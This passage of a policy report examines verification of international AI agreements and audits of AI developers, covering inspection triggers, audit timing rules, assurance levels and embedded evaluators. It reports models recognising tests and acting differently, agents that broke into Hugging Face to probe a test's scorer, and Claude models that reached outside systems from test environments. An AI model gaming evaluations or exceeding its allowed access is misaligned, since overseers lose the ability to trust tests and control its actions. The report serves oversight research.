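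A right to request inspections may also go unused, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties for Uppsala University. They propose to monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services continuously and have anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another in public.

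Automatic triggers can cause too many false alarms. If inspectors monitored 200 data centres and each set off a false alarm every two years, they would make 100 unnecessary inspections a year, five times the limit that Article X sets for one country. Automatic triggers can also tip off the operator. If the rules require an inspection after a certain rise in power use, the operator can see the rise on its own meters and know that a team is coming. The inspectors would have to keep the exact trigger secret or make some visits at random.

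### Civilian work, other people's secrets and rented machines

Chemical weapons inspectors can check whether a nerve agent is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge which capabilities are dangerous. A limit on the number of operations avoids some of that judgement, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so the 10²⁴ limit would permit more capable models each year.

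If a freeze meant switching off a data centre, it would interrupt hospitals, banks and shops that use the same machines but had nothing to do with the suspected run. Governments would therefore hesitate to order one on thin evidence. A freeze that only recorded activity would avoid this, which is another reason to install the devices beforehand.

Daley's main objection is that monitoring could reveal secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data that a rival stores today. If it restricts access to protect its secrets, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, which makes the government more afraid of leaks. Daley wants every monitoring method to let the inspected party check exactly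 what it has disclosed, though he says it is conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

The fibre splitters in the design by Cankaya and colleagues partly address confidentiality. Inspectors receive only hashes, but the facility that repeats the computations still has to process the underlying data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides data even from the machine's owner, is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

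Daley also warns that finding a forbidden run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors can destroy a hidden stock of nerve agent when they find it, but they cannot recover a model once copies exist elsewhere. This weakens the case for records that inspectors sample weeks later, because even a perfect record would prove the violation without undoing it. Random memory snapshots checked by machine within hours would help more, as would requiring approval before large runs start.

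Computing also crosses borders more easily than uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers could get around checks that depend on where chips are by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Suppose a company in one country rents machines from a firm in a second country, and the machines are in a building in a third. An inspectorate would have to notify the government of the third country, which might have no part in the violation and no power over the customer. The owner of the building, the owner of the machines and the customer might all learn of the visit, and any of them could leak it. Continuous records help here as well, since a leak cannot change them, but only if all three countries have accepted the recording devices.

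### Talks and possible trials

The United States and China, which lead in AI, have not agreed to any inspections of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary described an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions closer communication on AI risks and human control. Neither account mentions inspections.

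The commitment on military decisions would also be very hard to inspect. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for AI-enabled weapons are barely verifiable today and would still be only partly verifiable after five years of work, because the systems are mobile and secret. Inspectors at a data centre would learn little about whether an officer had approved a strike.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted before the summit in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time. They say an earlier obstacle is that AI companies do not now give their own governments the information that even an incident channel would need, and that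 no US federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

Some of the methods may be easier to test under export controls. A seller or government that wants to confirm where exported chips are has the same problem as a treaty inspector, but it can make cooperation a condition of sale. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China objected.

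*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes such checks partly as a trial for later agreements. In one, an auditor directs staff through a data centre by live video and chooses where the camera goes next. In another, which the paper describes as novel, the buyer receives a random request to send chips back at short notice. Short notice suits this check because a buyer who still has the chips only needs to take them out of the rack and post them, while a buyer who has passed them on would have to get them back from the new owner if the request named particular chips, which could take days or weeks if they were in another country.

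## Notice and test awareness in audits of AI developers

An AI model can recognise a test from its content and behave differently, whereas a uranium cylinder weighs the same whether or not inspectors are in the room. The developer also knows when auditors are coming, usually because it hired them and agreed the dates in a contract. Foreknowledge in the sense used for Iraq hardly arises, because the developer normally has weeks or months of warning.

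### What the rules say about timing

| Arrangement | Who starts the check | Rule on timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission sets a deadline for access |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | The developer, which hires an auditor | Once a year |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer, if it chooses | Up to 30 days of access before a release |
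| Secure AI Act, a US Senate bill | The developer, before each release | At least 21 days of access before a release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The developer, which hires an auditor | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying. It can demand access through the developer's API, the interface that outside software uses to reach a model, or by other means, including the source code.

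The request for access must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Before sending it, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards, so the developer can learn what concerns the Commission well before anyone examines the model. Article 92 sets no minimum notice period, and the Commission could in principle demand access within a day, but the article gives officials no right to arrive unannounced.

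The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, covers developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the law and their own published safety framework. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act sets no notice period and does not provide for surprise visits. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

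The Act also protects safety staff who tell the state about a violation or a serious danger. They can do this at any time without the developer knowing, so these reports are the closest thing in the law to an unannounced inspection.

Federal checks are voluntary. Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. In September the framework for these reviews was still secret, and *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the US advocacy group ARI, urged the president to publish it. Until he did, outsiders could not check what the government had agreed with developers about timing.

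Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers of the most capable models to give the National Security Agency the weights and the software needed to run them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers could release a model before the agency finished testing it. If a developer gave no access, the attorney general would have to warn it and wait seven days before enforcing the rule, so the model could be on sale for a week before the developer had to do anything. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

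Under the White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, each company is to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The clause does not specify when the auditor may visit or what it may examine. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method.

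The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to check against.

### What evaluators get before a release

The developer chooses the release date, so it also decides how long outsiders have with the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement as a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence the timing of the work, its scope, and what the evaluators publish.

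Evaluators can have very little time to test a model before its release. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received its first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic released the model 12 days later, on 5 February. In that time, an evaluator can run tests it has already prepared, but it has little time to design new ones when the results are puzzling.

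A longer period would help evaluators, but it wouldn't determine which models they see. Developers keep many versions, including internal ones that staff use with fewer restrictions, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can find the best-known product well controlled and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Suppose a developer has 20 models in use and one lacks proper safeguards. If auditors pick five at random, they have a 25% chance of choosing it, but if the developer picks the five, it can leave that model out. Having the developer commit to a full list of its models before the auditors choose matters more here than surprise. Auditors would still miss a model left off the list, unless they could also account for the computing power that trained it.

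The model can also change after the audit. A developer can relax a filter, connect a new tool or rewrite the standing instructions in an afternoon, so a result may be out of date within days. For longer audits, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model customers use. This serves part of the purpose of a movement freeze, though it detects a substitution instead of preventing it.

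Evaluators also have to keep their questions secret. If they send a test through the developer's API, the developer can record it and train the next model on it, so part of next year's test could be known in advance even if nobody leaks it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose secure environments in which the developer can't watch the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this that uses the confidential computing features of H100 chips, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

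### Models that recognise a test

Apollo was short of time to test Claude Opus 4.6, and it also had difficulty with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model very often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

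The main measurement comes from a September 2025 report by Apollo Research and OpenAI on an experimental OpenAI training run. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the researchers looked for passages in which it reasoned that it was in a test. The share of cases with such passages rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. Models also took fewer covert actions, such as concealing relevant information, when they recognised a test than when they did not, and the researchers found evidence that the recognition itself caused the difference.

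The 20.6% covers only what the model wrote down, so it may be too low if the model recognised some tests without mentioning it. The figure may also overstate the effect on the model's behaviour, because the model might raise the possibility of a test and then carry on as usual.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 opportunities in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. The table shows the chance that evaluators see at least one case of misbehaviour in 1,000 independent tests.

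| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of seeing misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 20.6% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% |
| All | 0% |

If a model recognises a fifth of the tests, evaluators could compensate by running about a quarter more. If it recognises 90%, they would need ten times as many, and if it recognises all of them, no number would be enough. This calculation assumes that the model recognises every kind of test equally often. But a test of honesty has to offer an opportunity to be dishonest, and that opportunity, such as an unguarded password in a suspiciously tidy fictional company, may be what lets the model recognise the test. If the 206 tests the model recognised were the only ones that offered such an opportunity, the other 794 would reveal almost nothing about its honesty.

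A model that can tell it is being tested resembles a state that expects inspectors. Its behaviour during the test is poor evidence of its behaviour at other times, so a clean result can mislead. But a state needs hours to remove evidence, while a model can change its behaviour immediately, so shortening the notice doesn't help. Changing the schedule doesn't help either, because the model recognises the test from cues in the test itself, not from a leaked date. Random inspections work because the forbidden activity is already under way when inspectors arrive, whereas a test creates the situation it examines.

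A model can also mistake real work for a test. It may then behave unusually well, or it may do something harmful because it treats the consequences as imaginary.

Developers and evaluators are also often on the same side. A company that wants to know whether its model is safe is harmed as much by a misleading test as the auditor is. Iraq and UNSCOM never shared such an interest. The company can help by building tests from records of real use, or by letting evaluators examine the model's inner workings for signs that it has recognised a test. A dishonest company could instead exploit the model's ability to recognise tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave safely only when it recognises a test, or cause this by accident by training it repeatedly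 on material that resembles the tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, did something closer to spying on the inspectors. During a test of their hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Evaluators therefore have to protect their scoring methods from the model under test as well as from its developer.

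The surest way to check whether models behave the same outside tests is to monitor them in ordinary use. Illinois will require developers to report within 72 hours when a model deceives them to get round their controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The rule sensibly excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it, but this means the state will learn of reportable deception only if the developer's monitoring catches it.

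### The level that includes surprise visits

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by how much confidence they justify. The dates in the last column are estimates from January 2026, and all but the first depend on early investment.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What could still escape them | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
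| AAL-2 | Months or more | Samples of training logs, staff interviews, models without safeguards | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and their inner workings, authority to examine any decision | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

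AAL-4 is for a developer that might use every opportunity to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade" and envision uses such as checking that American and Chinese companies follow a common safety standard. Auditors would visit buildings and interview staff at short notice, and some inspections would be unannounced. Several teams with no shared suppliers or software would check the same claims, so corrupting one team would not be enough. Employees could earn a bounty for revealing computing power that the company had not accounted for.

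Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-4 "appears infeasible today", and the surprise visits are probably the smallest obstacle. Auditors would also need hardware that can produce proof of what it has been running, logs that can't be altered unnoticed, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Without such records, a team that arrives without warning could see the equipment but not verify what it had been running. Cost looks like a smaller problem. The estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4 is several million dollars a year, and a $5 million audit would cost 1% of the revenue of the smallest developer the Illinois law covers.

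Some short-notice methods would be useful long before then. If auditors interview two engineers separately on the same morning they request the interviews, the engineers have no time to agree on an account or rehearse one with the company's lawyers. Auditors could also wait until the company has handed over its list of safety decisions before choosing which one to trace from the first risk assessment to the final approval.

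If a developer refuses such a request, the auditor has to decide what the refusal means. Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference if the company gives no adequate justification. They cite standards for financial audits, which let auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Qualifying or withholding an opinion seems better than the US government's response to Iraq, because it denies the company a clean report without claiming to know what it was hiding.

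### Evaluators who stay

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators would largely remove the advance notice that comes with a visit, as stationing resident inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile plant.

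If a developer used an unsafe internal model for ten days, four surprise one-day visits a year would have about an 11% chance of overlapping with that use. An evaluator who works in the building would be there for all ten days. If that evaluator noticed only half of such episodes and reported only a quarter of those, they would still expose 12.5% of them, more than the visitors would expose even if they noticed and reported every episode that overlapped with a visit.

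Embedded evaluators would have a harder job than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who could concentrate on one gate. A model can do harm without leaving the company, and an evaluator can't follow thousands of experiments at once. Evaluators would have to choose what to look at, and if they used company laptops and accounts, the company could see which files they opened. Someone hiding misconduct might then learn of an investigation weeks before it reached them. Evaluators with their own copy of the logs could search it without alerting anyone.

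Evaluators may also become captured and come to share the company's interests. They eat lunch with the people they assess and may hope to work for them. The inspectors at Votkinsk faced less temptation because they worked for a rival government, which wanted them to find violations. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and at AAL-3 and above they want someone other than the developer to pay. Rotating staff would also help, but new arrivals need months to learn how a company works. A captured evaluator may be worse than none, since the company can point to the evaluator's presence as a sign of safety.

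Embedded evaluators could also leak information from developers, because they learn about unreleased products and research methods. An organisation that works with several developers could carry one company's ideas to another, even unintentionally. UNSCOM's experience with experts lent by governments is a warning, because an evaluator who also reported to a government would give companies a good reason to restrict access. Some companies negotiating mergers use "clean teams", which see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Evaluators could adopt the same rule.

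### The developers' case for notice

Developers have good reasons to want notice of an audit. Their most valuable possession, a model's weights, can be copied by a thief, and each additional person with access adds a risk of theft or sabotage. Export controls may bar foreign auditors from seeing some information, and it takes time to work out what they can see. The Illinois law lets a developer protect trade secrets by confining the review to its own premises and restricting note-taking and copying. These limits are a form of managed access, and a company that had only an hour to devise them might refuse more than it needed to.

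Safety is a stronger reason for advance notice in AI audits than it was in most treaty inspections, because the test itself can be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Evaluators often need a version of a model without its safeguards to see the worst it can do, and a test environment built in a hurry is more likely to have a gap in it.

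Most of this preparation does not depend on what a particular audit will examine. Months ahead, a developer can vet the auditors, issue secure laptops, build an isolated test environment and agree on how to handle secrets. Auditors could then ask for a specific log or interview on an hour's notice, much as INF inspectors named the site they would visit only after landing.

Tests that occupy many chips will still need days of warning. The warning does little harm if the developer first gives the auditors a fingerprint of the exact model. The fingerprint does not cover the filters and instructions around the model, which the auditors would have to record separately.
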